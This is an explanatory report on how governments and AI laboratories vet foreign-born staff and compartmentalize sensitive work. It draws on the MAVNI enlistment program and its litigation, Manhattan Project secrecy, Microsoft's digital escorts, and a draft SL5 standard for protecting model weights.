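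The services wanted doctors, nurses and people who knew certain languages and the associated cultures. Refugees, people with asylum and holders of most temporary visas, including the O visa, could apply, so the Chinese researcher's immigration status would not have excluded her. Her AI skills would not have helped, because the program had no category for them. She also could not have enlisted as a Chinese speaker under the final rules, because the September 2016 language list did not include Chinese.

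MAVNI recruits used the fast route to citizenship for people who serve during a designated period of hostilities. USCIS accepted a single day of qualifying service. It normally processed applications during the ten-week basic training course and naturalized recruits by the end. Under a 2016 enlistment contract, recruits could expect to start training within 180 days, so they could hope to become citizens in about eight months. The military required them by contract to apply for citizenship, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Nio v. United States Department of Homeland Security*.

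The program grew well beyond the original trial. By fiscal year 2016, the limit was 5,200 recruits, according to AILA's *DOD Fact Sheet on MAVNI Recruitment Pilot Program* (2016). The Army, which took nearly all MAVNI recruits, recruited 10,892 people in total, according to a court ruling reproduced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Tiwari v. Shanahan* (2019).

The number who became citizens is less clear. One judge wrote that more than 10,000 became citizens, but this is probably the number who enlisted, since about 2,400 were still waiting for their background checks in May 2017. The soldiers who sued in *Tiwari* estimated more than 5,000. Defense Department witnesses at the trial did not know the number.

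### How the checks grew

In February 2010 James Clapper, then the Pentagon's top intelligence official, warned that MAVNI soldiers on active duty had not received enough counterintelligence screening. That August the Defense Department ordered a much deeper background investigation for current and future recruits, and recruitment stopped until May 2012 while officials put the changes into effect.

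Margaret Stock, a retired Army officer, gave another reason for the pause when she testified in *Tiwari*. In November 2009, an Army psychiatrist, Nidal Hasan, carried out a mass shooting at Fort Hood in Texas. Hasan was American by birth, but Stock said many people assumed from his name that he had enlisted through MAVNI. The judge found her credible. Both explanations could be true, since the shooting could have increased the pressure for checks that Clapper wanted anyway.

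From 2012, recruits had to go through three checks:

- a Tier 5 background investigation
- a search for their names in intelligence and law-enforcement databases, called a National Intelligence Agency Check
- a counterintelligence review, with an interview or polygraph if officials had concerns

An American-born soldier needed only the first of these for a Top Secret clearance. MAVNI recruits needed all three to serve as ordinary soldiers.

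The biggest change came on 30 September 2016, when the U.S. Department of Defense's *Military Accessions Vital to the National Interest Pilot Program Extension* (2016) stopped recruits from beginning basic training until investigators had finished every check and the service had found them suitable. Officials would base that decision largely on the thirteen guidelines they use for clearances, so a recruit's relatives abroad could keep him out of the Army even if his job involved no secrets. The memo also barred MAVNI soldiers from clearances until they had completed their first enlistment, and cut the annual limit to 1,400.

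The memo also ordered continuous monitoring of everyone who had ever enlisted through the program, for as long as they had any connection with the department, including as civilians working for contractors. At the *Tiwari* trial, government witnesses accepted that the monitoring would cover a former MAVNI soldier who drove a truck for Boeing and never saw anything classified. A former soldier working on a Pentagon contract at an AI laboratory would presumably have been monitored too.

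### Recruits left waiting

MAVNI had stopped accepting new recruits in June 2016, but the new rules applied to people who had already signed up. The Army put many of them in its Delayed Training Program, where they drilled as reservists while they waited. In May 2017 officials proposed discharging nearly all of the roughly 2,400 reservists whose investigations were unfinished. The department later said it had not adopted the proposal. Reservists could normally stay in the delayed program for only two years, so in July the department allowed them a third.

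Enlisting did not give a recruit a new immigration status. Some recruits joined on student visas, expecting to become citizens within the year, but a visa could run out while the Army was still checking the recruit's background. The recruit might then no longer have permission to live in the United States. The Migration Policy Institute reports that lapses in temporary status had affected more than 1,000 recruits by May 2017.

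Waiting recruits could not solve the problem by applying for citizenship, because USCIS put their applications on hold in April 2017. On 7 July it told its officers not to interview or naturalize any MAVNI applicant until the Defense Department had finished all its enhanced checks.

A recruit whom the Army found unsuitable could also lose the fast route to citizenship that military service offers. The Army describes a discharge before basic training as "uncharacterized", which is meant to be neutral. But USCIS allows former soldiers to use the military route only if they left under honourable conditions, and it does not count an uncharacterized discharge as honourable. A recruit could therefore become ineligible because he had an uncle in a foreign army, even if nobody had found anything wrong with his own conduct.

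The program's authorization expired on 30 September 2017.

### What the courts decided

Soldiers challenged several parts of the process and won most of the main rulings. None of the rulings required the department to resume recruitment.

*Kirwa v. Department of Defense* concerned the certificate of honourable service that a soldier needs before applying for citizenship. In October 2017 the department decided to withhold it until a recruit had passed all security checks. A federal court in Washington blocked this policy in a preliminary ruling that year and ordered the department to certify reservists who had completed at least one day of drills. By May 2019 the department had granted more than 1,600 certificates.

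*Nio v. United States Department of Homeland Security*, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, concerned the next step, when soldiers had their certificates but USCIS would not decide their applications. In 2017, Judge Ellen Huvelle read classified reports on the program and at first refused to block the policy, because it seemed a reasonable response to security concerns. In May 2019, she ruled for the soldiers on a narrower point.

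USCIS said it was waiting because the military's checks might reveal facts about an applicant's character. Huvelle accepted that this could justify waiting for the investigation, but not for the Army's later decision on whether the person was suitable to serve, because the Army based that decision on facts investigators had already collected. By waiting for it, USCIS would learn only whether the applicant was about to receive a disqualifying discharge. Huvelle therefore struck down that part of the policy. By then, more than 1,200 of the roughly 2,000 current and former class members had become citizens.

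The plaintiffs in *Tiwari* were 17 soldiers who had already become citizens. They objected to the database checks that the department repeated every two years on MAVNI soldiers, but on anyone else only for a specific reason. In January 2019 Judge Thomas Zilly ruled that the policy was unconstitutional discrimination by national origin, since everyone who enlisted through MAVNI had been born abroad. He accepted that national security was a compelling interest, but found that the department had not shown that it needed to keep checking citizens who had passed such demanding checks when they enlisted. The Justice Department told Congress that it strongly disagreed but would not appeal.

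The temporary ban on clearances had already harmed some of the plaintiffs. Valdeta Mehanja, who had more than 2,000 hours of flying experience, lost her chance to become an Army helicopter pilot because she could not get a clearance before she became too old to apply for officer training. The department had lifted the ban in June 2017, after the soldiers sued. By the time of the trial, according to the government, ten of the 17 had Secret or Top Secret clearances.

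Zilly relied partly on *Huynh v. Carlucci* (1988), whose facts are even closer to a naturalized AI researcher's situation. The Defense Department had refused clearances to naturalized citizens from about 30 countries unless they had been citizens for five years or US residents for ten. A federal court blocked that rule too. The department would probably face a similar challenge if it gave researchers fast citizenship and then made them, as a group, wait longer than other citizens for a clearance. These are district court decisions, so other judges would not have to follow them.

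Another case, *Samma v. Department of Defense*, covered other non-citizens in the armed forces. The department had required them to serve for a minimum period before it would certify their service. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Samma v. United States Department of Defense*, the soldiers complained that the delay kept them from promotion and from sponsoring relatives for immigration. A judge struck down the minimum periods in August 2020.

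### How well the soldiers did

The Army commissioned two studies of MAVNI, from the Human Resources Research Organization and the RAND Corporation. Figures from the court record show large differences between MAVNI recruits and other soldiers.

| Measure | MAVNI soldiers | Other soldiers |
|---|---|---|
| Had a degree or other qualification beyond high school | 65.8% | 8.9% |
| Average years of education | 15.4 | 12.4 |
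| Average score on the military entrance test | 74.2 | 63.8 |
| Left within three years | About 8% | About 32% |

The Army was clearly getting well-qualified people. The low departure rate is weaker evidence of commitment than it looks, because a soldier who left in disgrace within five years could lose his citizenship, a penalty American-born soldiers do not face. The departure figures also cover only three years, so they do not show how many MAVNI soldiers stayed after the five-year period ended.

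### Claims of infiltration and fraud

Defense Department witnesses said hostile governments had tried to place agents in MAVNI and to recruit soldiers who had already joined. They mentioned unexplained wealth, hidden foreign travel and unreported contacts with intelligence officers. But these claims came from classified documents the government did not submit as evidence, and Zilly decided the case without reading them. One source of official concern, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Military Services' Compliance with Military Accessions Vital to the National* (2017), was marked Secret. Huvelle had read it and taken it seriously, so the concerns were not frivolous, but outsiders cannot tell how many agents, if any, it identified.

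The examples officials gave publicly were much less convincing. Roger Smith, the department's chief of personnel security, had said some recruits had entered on fraudulent visas to attend universities that did not exist. At trial he could name only the University of Northern New Jersey, a fake school the Department of Homeland Security had created to catch dishonest visa brokers. Some recruits may have known the school was fake, but the government had probably deceived others.

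Smith also said that 13 percent of MAVNI soldiers had been found unsuitable or ineligible for classified access, and that 1 percent of other personnel had been denied clearances. This comparison is misleading because the first figure includes people who failed the test for military service, while the second counts only clearance denials. Smith could not separate the two groups. MAVNI recruits also went through more checks, and almost all of them presumably had relatives abroad, which the guidelines count as a possible risk. The 13 percent figure therefore shows that officials found something worrying in many recruits' files, but not that these recruits were 13 times as likely as other personnel to be spies.

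### Ji Chaoqun

The one well-documented espionage case, that of Ji Chaoqun, is serious. Ji came to the United States from China on a student visa in 2013 and earned a master's degree in electrical engineering. A Chinese intelligence officer, Xu Yanjun, had recruited him. According to VOA, Ji supplied biographical information on about eight possible recruits. All were naturalized citizens from China or Taiwan, and some worked for US defence contractors.

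In 2016 Ji enlisted in the Army Reserve through MAVNI. He denied in his application any contact with a foreign government in the past seven years, and he again hid his relationship with Xu when an Army officer interviewed him, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. FCW's *Chinese spy sentenced to 8 years in federal prison* (2023) reports that he hoped to get citizenship and a clearance, then a cybersecurity job in the US government. Federal agents arrested him in September 2018. A jury convicted him in 2022 of acting as an unregistered Chinese agent, conspiracy and lying to the Army, and a judge sentenced him in January 2023 to eight years in prison.

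Ji's plan is what critics of fast citizenship fear. According to testimony in *Tiwari*, however, he did not reach basic training, and the FBI investigation that led to his arrest began in 2015 or 2016. Zilly took this as evidence that the government could catch an infiltrator without the stricter rules of September 2016. That is fair, but the case does not show that the Army's own screening would have caught him. The questionnaire and interview relied on truthful answers, and he lied in both.

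ClearanceJobs (2019) reported that only one of roughly 10,000 MAVNI soldiers was known to have faced espionage-related charges. With the Army's total of 10,892, that is

1 / 10,892 ≈ 0.9 known cases per 10,000 recruits

A single case cannot establish a precise rate. If known cases occur at random, a count of one is consistent with an underlying rate of about 0.02 to 5 per 10,000. The count also leaves out uncaught spies, agents the Army quietly discharged, and any later cases not publicly linked to the program. As of November 2018, the government had not charged any naturalized MAVNI soldier with espionage or any other crime.

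The low count is reassuring about the program as it was, but it does not show that the checks were unnecessary. Many recruits had passed demanding checks, which may partly explain the low count.

### Attempts to revive the program

MAVNI was still suspended in May 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Non-citizens can still serve by other routes, and nearly 50,000 were in the active and reserve forces in February 2026. The Defense Department could restart MAVNI without a new law because the secretary still has the power to enlist people with vital skills.

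Congress restricted that power in August 2018. Recruits admitted under it cannot start training until the service has completed their security checks, and a military department that wants more than 1,000 of them in a year must first notify Congress. The law does not require the checks to come before enlistment, so a revived program could again leave recruits waiting after they enlist.

The most relevant proposal, the Federation of American Scientists' *A Digital Military Talent Initiative for Noncitizen Technologists*, would amend the enlistment law and expand MAVNI's list of vital skills to include technology. The Chinese researcher might then qualify through her AI work, but she would have to join the armed forces. Probably few frontier researchers would enlist to gain citizenship, especially if a laboratory could get them a green card within a few years.

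### What a program for laboratories could borrow

The backlog is the clearest warning for anyone designing a similar program for AI researchers. If a program admits *A* people a year and investigators can finish *C* cases a year, where *A* is larger than *C*, then

people waiting after *t* years = *t* × (*A* − *C*)

Suppose four laboratories each nominate 325 non-citizens, the number in the middle case for the 1,000-researcher laboratory, and investigators can finish 500 cases a year. If the government accepts all 1,300 at once, 800 will still be waiting a year later, and the last will wait more than two and a half years. It would do better to accept 500 a year. The other 800 would still wait, but they could keep their existing visas and green-card applications and would not have planned around a promise the government could not keep.

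Applicants would also need secure immigration status until they got a decision. The Chinese researcher's O-1 visa depends on her work for a particular employer. If her laboratory took her off sensitive work during the checks and then dismissed her, she could lose her right to stay because of a delay she didn't cause. A better program would protect her status during the checks and for long enough afterwards to find another job or leave. It would also let her keep her place in the ordinary green-card queue if she failed the checks.

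Officials should also keep the decision on citizenship separate from the decision on access to secrets. Stephanie Miller, who ran the Pentagon's policy on recruitment standards, testified that someone with a relative in a foreign intelligence agency might be unsuitable for the military but still fit to become a citizen. Similarly, if a researcher with parents in China had to pass the clearance guidelines to naturalize, she could be denied citizenship because of a family tie that immigration officers would ordinarily accept.

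The military's exchange of citizenship for service would be hard to copy for AI researchers. A soldier is under military discipline, works directly for the government and can lose his new citizenship if he is discharged under other than honourable conditions, whereas a laboratory employee can resign to join a startup. Congress could make a researcher's citizenship depend on several years of classified work, but a court might reject this because, under *Schneider v. Rusk*, naturalized citizens generally have the same rights as native-born citizens. The program would also need some equivalent of honourable service. A private employer should probably not certify it, since the employer could use a researcher's hopes of citizenship to stop her from leaving.

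MAVNI's security record is not much help in estimating the risk either. The program recruited mainly for medical and language skills, and no public figures show how many of its soldiers had access to Top Secret information. Someone who can copy a frontier model's weights is a far more attractive target than an Army nurse, so one known case among 10,892 soldiers could greatly understate the risk.

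The timing also differs, because the Army could keep recruits out of training until it had checked them, while the Chinese researcher already works on the models. Holding up her citizenship would delay her access to classified work without limiting what she can see today, so a laboratory worried about her current access to the models would have to restrict it directly.

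## Dividing the work so that fewer people need clearance

A laboratory can divide its work so that each researcher has access only to the parts their job requires, a practice called compartmentalization. This can reduce the number of jobs that require a clearance, though it doesn't change who is eligible for one. If only thirty jobs at the 1,000-researcher laboratory involve classified information, it matters much less that 325 of the researchers are non-citizens.

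The idea comes in three versions:

- *A small cleared team.* A few dozen citizens do the classified work in separate rooms and on separate computers, while the rest of the laboratory carries on as before.
- *Graded access.* The laboratory ranks its assets by how much harm a theft would do, and vets people more thoroughly for the dangerous ones. The company sets these levels itself, so non-citizens can hold them.
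- *Supervised access.* A cleared person watches an uncleared one work, or types in commands on their behalf.

Only the small cleared team can handle classified information. Company vetting cannot authorize anyone to read classified documents, and escorts in classified buildings are there to keep visitors from seeing them. Graded and supervised access are more useful for valuable unclassified assets such as model weights.

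### The Manhattan Project

The wartime program to build the atomic bomb is the best-known test of compartmentalization, and it relied heavily on foreign-born scientists. The rules were looser then, and a 1940 law let foreigners work on secret military contracts if the head of the relevant department consented in writing.

In August 1940, Army intelligence officers still advised against giving secret work to Enrico Fermi, whom they called "undoubtedly a Fascist", or to Leo Szilard, a Jewish refugee from Hungary whom they described as "very pro-German". But Szilard had fled the Nazis and had spent the previous year urging the US government to get ahead of Germany in atomic research. Civilian officials employed both men anyway, because the research depended on them. Szilard had conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, and Fermi was the leading experimenter on neutrons, the particles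 that drive it.

When the United States went to war with Italy in December 1941, Fermi became an enemy alien and needed permission to travel from his home in New Jersey to the laboratory in Chicago. He did not become a US citizen until July 1944. Szilard became one in March 1943. General Leslie Groves, who took charge of the project in September 1942, distrusted Szilard so much that he drafted a letter asking the attorney general to intern him. The secretary of war refused to send it. Szilard kept working in Chicago while government agents followed him, but he never joined the bomb designers at Los Alamos.

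Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, was born in Germany but had become a US citizen in March 1941. Under today's rules, he could have applied for a clearance when the project began, while Fermi and Szilard could not have.

Groves called compartmentalization "the very heart of security". He put uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium production at Hanford in Washington State and bomb design at Los Alamos in New Mexico. Most of the project's more than 100,000 workers did not know they were helping to build a bomb. At Oak Ridge, young women just out of high school kept the needles on control panels within range without knowing what the machines did, which was possible because engineers could reduce the job to instructions.

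Groves wanted similar divisions inside Los Alamos, but its director, Robert Oppenheimer, argued that physicists could not design the bomb without discussing the problem with each other. Groves reluctantly let scientists with the right badge talk freely inside the fence and attend a weekly colloquium on the whole project. In return, the Army censored their letters and restricted their travel.

That freedom probably saved time in the summer of 1944, when measurements showed that plutonium from the reactors would not work in the planned bomb. Within weeks, Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory around implosion, a different design in which explosives squeeze the plutonium from all sides. Scientists who already understood the overall problem could change jobs quickly.

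### Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall

The same openness let one spy inside the fence learn a great deal. Klaus Fuchs had been a communist in Germany before he fled to Britain in 1933. British security officials had a report of his politics, but they thought the evidence weak and needed physicists, so they cleared him for atomic research. He became a British subject in 1942, and by then he had been passing secrets to the Soviet Union for about a year. When he came to America with the British team, Groves's officers accepted Britain's assurances instead of investigating him themselves. Fuchs joined Bethe's division in August 1944 to work on implosion, and in 1945 he gave a Soviet courier a detailed description of the plutonium bomb.

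Theodore Hall was born in New York. He was an 18-year-old Harvard physicist when he arrived at Los Alamos in January 1944. That October, while on leave, he offered his services to Soviet intelligence. He later said he had feared what would happen if only America had the bomb. American codebreakers identified him from Soviet messages, and the FBI questioned him in 1951, but prosecutors never charged him.

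A citizens-only rule would have excluded Fuchs, but not Hall or David Greenglass, an American-born machinist at Los Alamos who also passed secrets. Tighter internal divisions might have limited what Hall and Greenglass knew, but would have done less to limit what Fuchs knew, because his job was to work on implosion. The Soviets could also check Hall's and Fuchs's reports against each other, which made both spies more useful.

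Even at Oak Ridge, an American-born Soviet agent named George Koval could cross the divisions because his job, monitoring radiation, took him through many of the buildings. At an AI laboratory, system administrators and security engineers hold the equivalent jobs. They may know little about research but can access almost everything.

### Microsoft's digital escorts

Groves gave Fermi a bodyguard, John Baudino, who went almost everywhere with him. Baudino could keep strangers away, but he was not a physicist and could not have told whether Fermi was falsifying his calculations. The system Microsoft built to maintain the Pentagon's computers had the same weakness.

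In July 2025 ProPublica revealed that engineers in China had helped maintain Defense Department cloud systems for nearly a decade. The systems held sensitive data just below the classified level. The department required people who handled such data to be citizens, nationals or permanent residents, so Microsoft hired US-based "digital escorts" with security clearances. An engineer in China would take on a support request, join an escort on a video call and send commands, which the escort entered into the government's system.

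Many escorts could not judge what they were typing. One contractor advertised the job with pay starting at $18 an hour and required a Secret clearance, but preferred technical skills without requiring them. Its team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers in China. Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, said escorts would have "no idea" if a script labelled as a repair did something malicious. He said an escort provided a recording and a witness.

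Microsoft replied that foreign engineers had no direct access to customer data and that it had other safeguards, including automated code reviews. Erickson thought the damage an engineer could do was limited. Nobody has publicly shown that an escorted engineer sabotaged anything, but an escort who can't recognize sabotage is unlikely to report it.

Pentagon officials had suggested that Microsoft hire US citizens to do the maintenance. The manager who negotiated for the company told ProPublica that this would have made the cloud too expensive for the government. Google later told ProPublica that it had no escort program and that the staff supporting its sensitive government systems met the citizenship and clearance requirements. Using such staff was evidently possible, though perhaps not at Microsoft's scale.

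Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth first wrote that foreign engineers from any country should "NEVER" maintain or access the department's systems. In August 2025 he announced a formal letter of concern to Microsoft, an investigation and an outside audit. Yet his department told ProPublica that escorted foreign engineers might be "an acceptable risk", depending partly on their country of origin.

The Pentagon issued new rules in September. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025), only "personnel from non-adversarial countries" may now work on the department's cloud systems. Escorts must be technically qualified in the work they supervise, and companies must log each command with the identities and countries of origin of the escort and the engineer. The Pentagon kept supervised access but tried to fix the escorts'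 lack of skill. The wording might allow an escorted Canadian but exclude the Chinese researcher, even though she works in San Francisco.

A frontier laboratory could supply much better escorts, because a cleared citizen on the same team can read the code. But that person's time is expensive. If 30 uncleared researchers each needed 10 supervised hours a week, and an escort could watch only one person at a time, supervision would take 300 hours a week, the full working time of seven or eight skilled engineers. Requiring two escorts per researcher would double that. Even an expert might miss a subtle flaw planted in training code, so supervision is probably better at preventing someone from copying files than at detecting sabotage.

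### Model weights

Model weights are the easiest asset to isolate, because most researchers need to use a model but don't need to copy it. They can send it questions through an interface while the weights stay on computers that few people can access.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a laboratory might divide its work this way. It is a draft written for the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that works with security staff from laboratories, government and data centres. SL5, or Security Level 5, is a term from a 2024 RAND Corporation report for a level of protection that could plausibly stop a top-priority operation by the most capable foreign intelligence services.

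Under the draft, weights stay in "weight enclaves", each inside a single building. Nobody may freely write and run code there. A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model or study its internal workings must submit a program, which the laboratory tests and cryptographically signs before it runs. Two people must approve sensitive operations.

The draft also calls for a physical limit on how fast data can leave an enclave. If the weights take up *W* bytes and the connection carries at most *B* bytes per second, then

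time needed to copy the weights out = *W* / *B*

The task force has not settled on a limit. At a hypothetical limit of 100 kilobytes per second, transferring one terabyte of weights out would take about 116 days, which gives security staff time to notice, but a 50-kilobyte note on how to train the model would take half a second.

### Training code and research ideas

Training code is harder to protect because engineers must read it to improve it. A laboratory can split the code so that the person who filters training data never sees the software that coordinates the chips. It can also keep the most valuable settings in a file that few people can open. But the cause of a failed training run may be anywhere in the system, and an engineer who can see only one part may not find it.

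Research ideas are the hardest to contain. A useful idea, such as which kind of practice problem most improves a model's reasoning, may fit in a sentence. It can spread over lunch, in a code review or when someone changes employer. California courts generally refuse to enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so employees who leave often take their ideas with them. An internal AI assistant that can search every team's documents may also reveal ideas to the wrong person unless it checks that person's permissions first.

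A laboratory can therefore make it very hard for the Chinese researcher to steal the weights of a model she does research on, but it can't prevent her from learning how to build one.

### Dangerous-capability evaluations

These evaluations test whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. The work is fairly easy to divide because different people can write the questions, build the testing software and read the answers.

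Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains American nuclear weapons, described a working example in August 2025. The agency's specialists tested Anthropic's models and drew up a list of warning signs that could distinguish dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones. They wrote the list at a level they could share with Anthropic's technical staff, who then built a filter from it without needing access to the underlying weapons secrets.

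The method worked because officials could express what they knew as a list. It will work less well when the reason a model failed is itself classified. If officials say only that a model revealed classified information, an uncleared engineer must guess what to fix and may block a lot of harmless chemistry or physics.

Just Security's article on vetting foreign talent proposes vetting employees according to how much of this access they have. Most would need only a check of their immigration status and a search of government lists of restricted people. Those who use unreleased models or run weapons and cyber evaluations would undergo a review of their travel, business ties and contacts abroad. The few people who could move a model's weights or switch off its safeguards would face the most demanding vetting. The Canadian could probably pass at any of these levels.

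### The task force's five levels

Thiergart and colleagues propose a more detailed scale with five sensitivity levels (SenL). Every employee would complete a disclosure form modelled on the government's Standard Form 86, and the company would rescreen them every 13 to 18 months.

| Level | Main additions |
|---|---|
| SenL-1 and SenL-2 | Confidentiality agreement and consent to monitoring |
| SenL-3 | Reporting of foreign contacts and limits on second jobs |
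| SenL-4 | Interviews with the employee and references, notice of travel, two-person approval |
| SenL-5 | Special rules for people with custody of the weights, and restrictions after they leave |

The draft calls SenL-5 a "clearance", but a company decides who gets it, and it gives no access to government secrets. The published levels do not depend on citizenship. The task force lists how to screen non-citizens to an equivalent standard as an open question, so the draft does not settle whether the Chinese researcher could reach the upper levels.

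The draft also expresses doubt that companies can vet people well enough on their own. Companies cannot search intelligence files, and some states restrict how employers monitor staff. The draft suggests that laboratories may need government help, possibly through classified contracts or a new law.

Another problem is that the draft puts every workstation on the protected research network inside a secure zone, which only people at SenL-5 may enter without an escort. Taken literally, this would mean that hundreds of ordinary researchers need either the highest level of vetting or a constant escort, which would defeat much of the purpose of having five levels. The draft is only version 0.1, and the drafters may not have intended this.

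No laboratory is known to have adopted the full standard. MATS, a research training program, says the team is building mock data centres with frontier laboratories to test the design.

### Government help with vetting

On 5 June 2026, President Trump offered some of the help the drafters wanted. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to develop security partnerships with "willing" companies. These partnerships may include "assisting with personnel vetting", but they don't have to, so agencies could comply without vetting anyone.

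The deadline fell on 3 October. By early December, no agency appeared to have announced a vetting partnership with a frontier laboratory. Unannounced partnerships may exist, because the memorandum does not require agencies to publish their agreements and the work would be sensitive.

Officials could probably help most by checking employees' names against intelligence records, which could reveal a link to a foreign intelligence service that no private investigator would find. They could check the Canadian and the Chinese researcher as well as citizens. If the check found nothing, the laboratory would have more reason to trust the two researchers with unclassified work, but neither would become eligible for a clearance.

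### How laboratories staff classified work now

Public accounts suggest that AI laboratories use small cleared teams. An Anthropic executive told a court in March 2026 that cleared staff had built its models for classified systems. When OpenAI agreed in January 2025 to put a model on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, it said researchers with security clearances would advise on safety. Neither company has said how many cleared employees it has, or whether they also work on its ordinary models.

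Under this arrangement, a cleared engineer can use anything the open laboratory discovers, but she cannot tell the staff there about a classified problem. She can sometimes get help without revealing the problem by asking a more general question. If a model keeps failing on long intelligence reports, for example, she might ask the Canadian how to improve its handling of long documents. But he can't help much if the failure depends on what the reports contain.

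The laboratories have also begun to divide their unclassified work. *OpenAI reportedly hires from the CIA as foreign spies target AI labs* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a Financial Times investigation published that November. OpenAI separates parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces" and sets different access rules for different meeting rooms. Meta houses its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other employees cannot enter, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit. Anthropic has hired people from the US intelligence community to watch for risks among its staff, and says it vets employees strictly.

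These measures restrict access by job, so a non-citizen can be allowed through a turnstile that keeps out a citizen. It is not clear from the accounts how many people each barrier excludes or whether any barrier has stopped a theft.

### Costs in speed and morale

The number of possible conversations gives a rough idea of what a laboratory loses. Among *n* people who can all talk freely, there are

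*n* × (*n* − 1) / 2 pairs

A laboratory of 1,000 researchers contains 499,500 possible pairs. Splitting it into ten sealed teams of 100 leaves only 49,500 pairs who can still talk freely, a 90 percent reduction. If the laboratory instead has a cleared team of 30 and leaves the other 970 researchers in an open group, 29,100 pairs, or about 6 percent of the total, are split between the two groups and cannot discuss the classified work. These figures exaggerate the practical loss because most pairs would never have had anything useful to discuss, but they show why a small cleared team restricts communication much less than dividing everyone.

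Most of the evidence on the effects of such losses comes from the Manhattan Project. Edward Condon, an American-born physicist and Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned after about six weeks at Los Alamos, largely because of the security rules. Szilard told a Senate committee after the war that compartmentalization had delayed the bomb by eighteen months, though he had quarrelled with Groves for years and nobody can test his estimate.

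Secrecy also created a danger at Oak Ridge. The physicist Emilio Segrè visited the plant and found that workers were handling enriched uranium in ways that might have started a chain reaction. Nobody had told them what made the material dangerous. Richard Feynman, then a physicist at Los Alamos, went to explain the danger, and the plant changed its procedures. An AI laboratory could make a similar mistake if the people who run a model did not know what a classified evaluation had found.

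Feynman also recalled a group of soldiers at Los Alamos who did calculations without knowing what the calculations were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, which was nine times as fast. Feynman credited the change to their new enthusiasm, but the group had also found faster methods. He told the story decades later.

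In a more systematic study, the economist Daniel Gross examined secrecy orders on more than 11,000 American patent applications during the Second World War. He found that the orders kept the inventions out of public view, but also reduced and delayed later inventions that built on them. Compartmentalization hides work from colleagues, who are more likely to have a use for it than the outsiders affected by those orders.

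No frontier laboratory appears to have published a comparison of its research before and after it restricted internal access. The loss to research could be small while the restricted projects are few and mostly concern government customers. It would grow if the laboratory restricted access to its main research. The Chinese researcher might keep her job and salary but no longer be able to join the projects that had brought her to the laboratory. If she left for that reason, the laboratory would lose her unclassified work as well.
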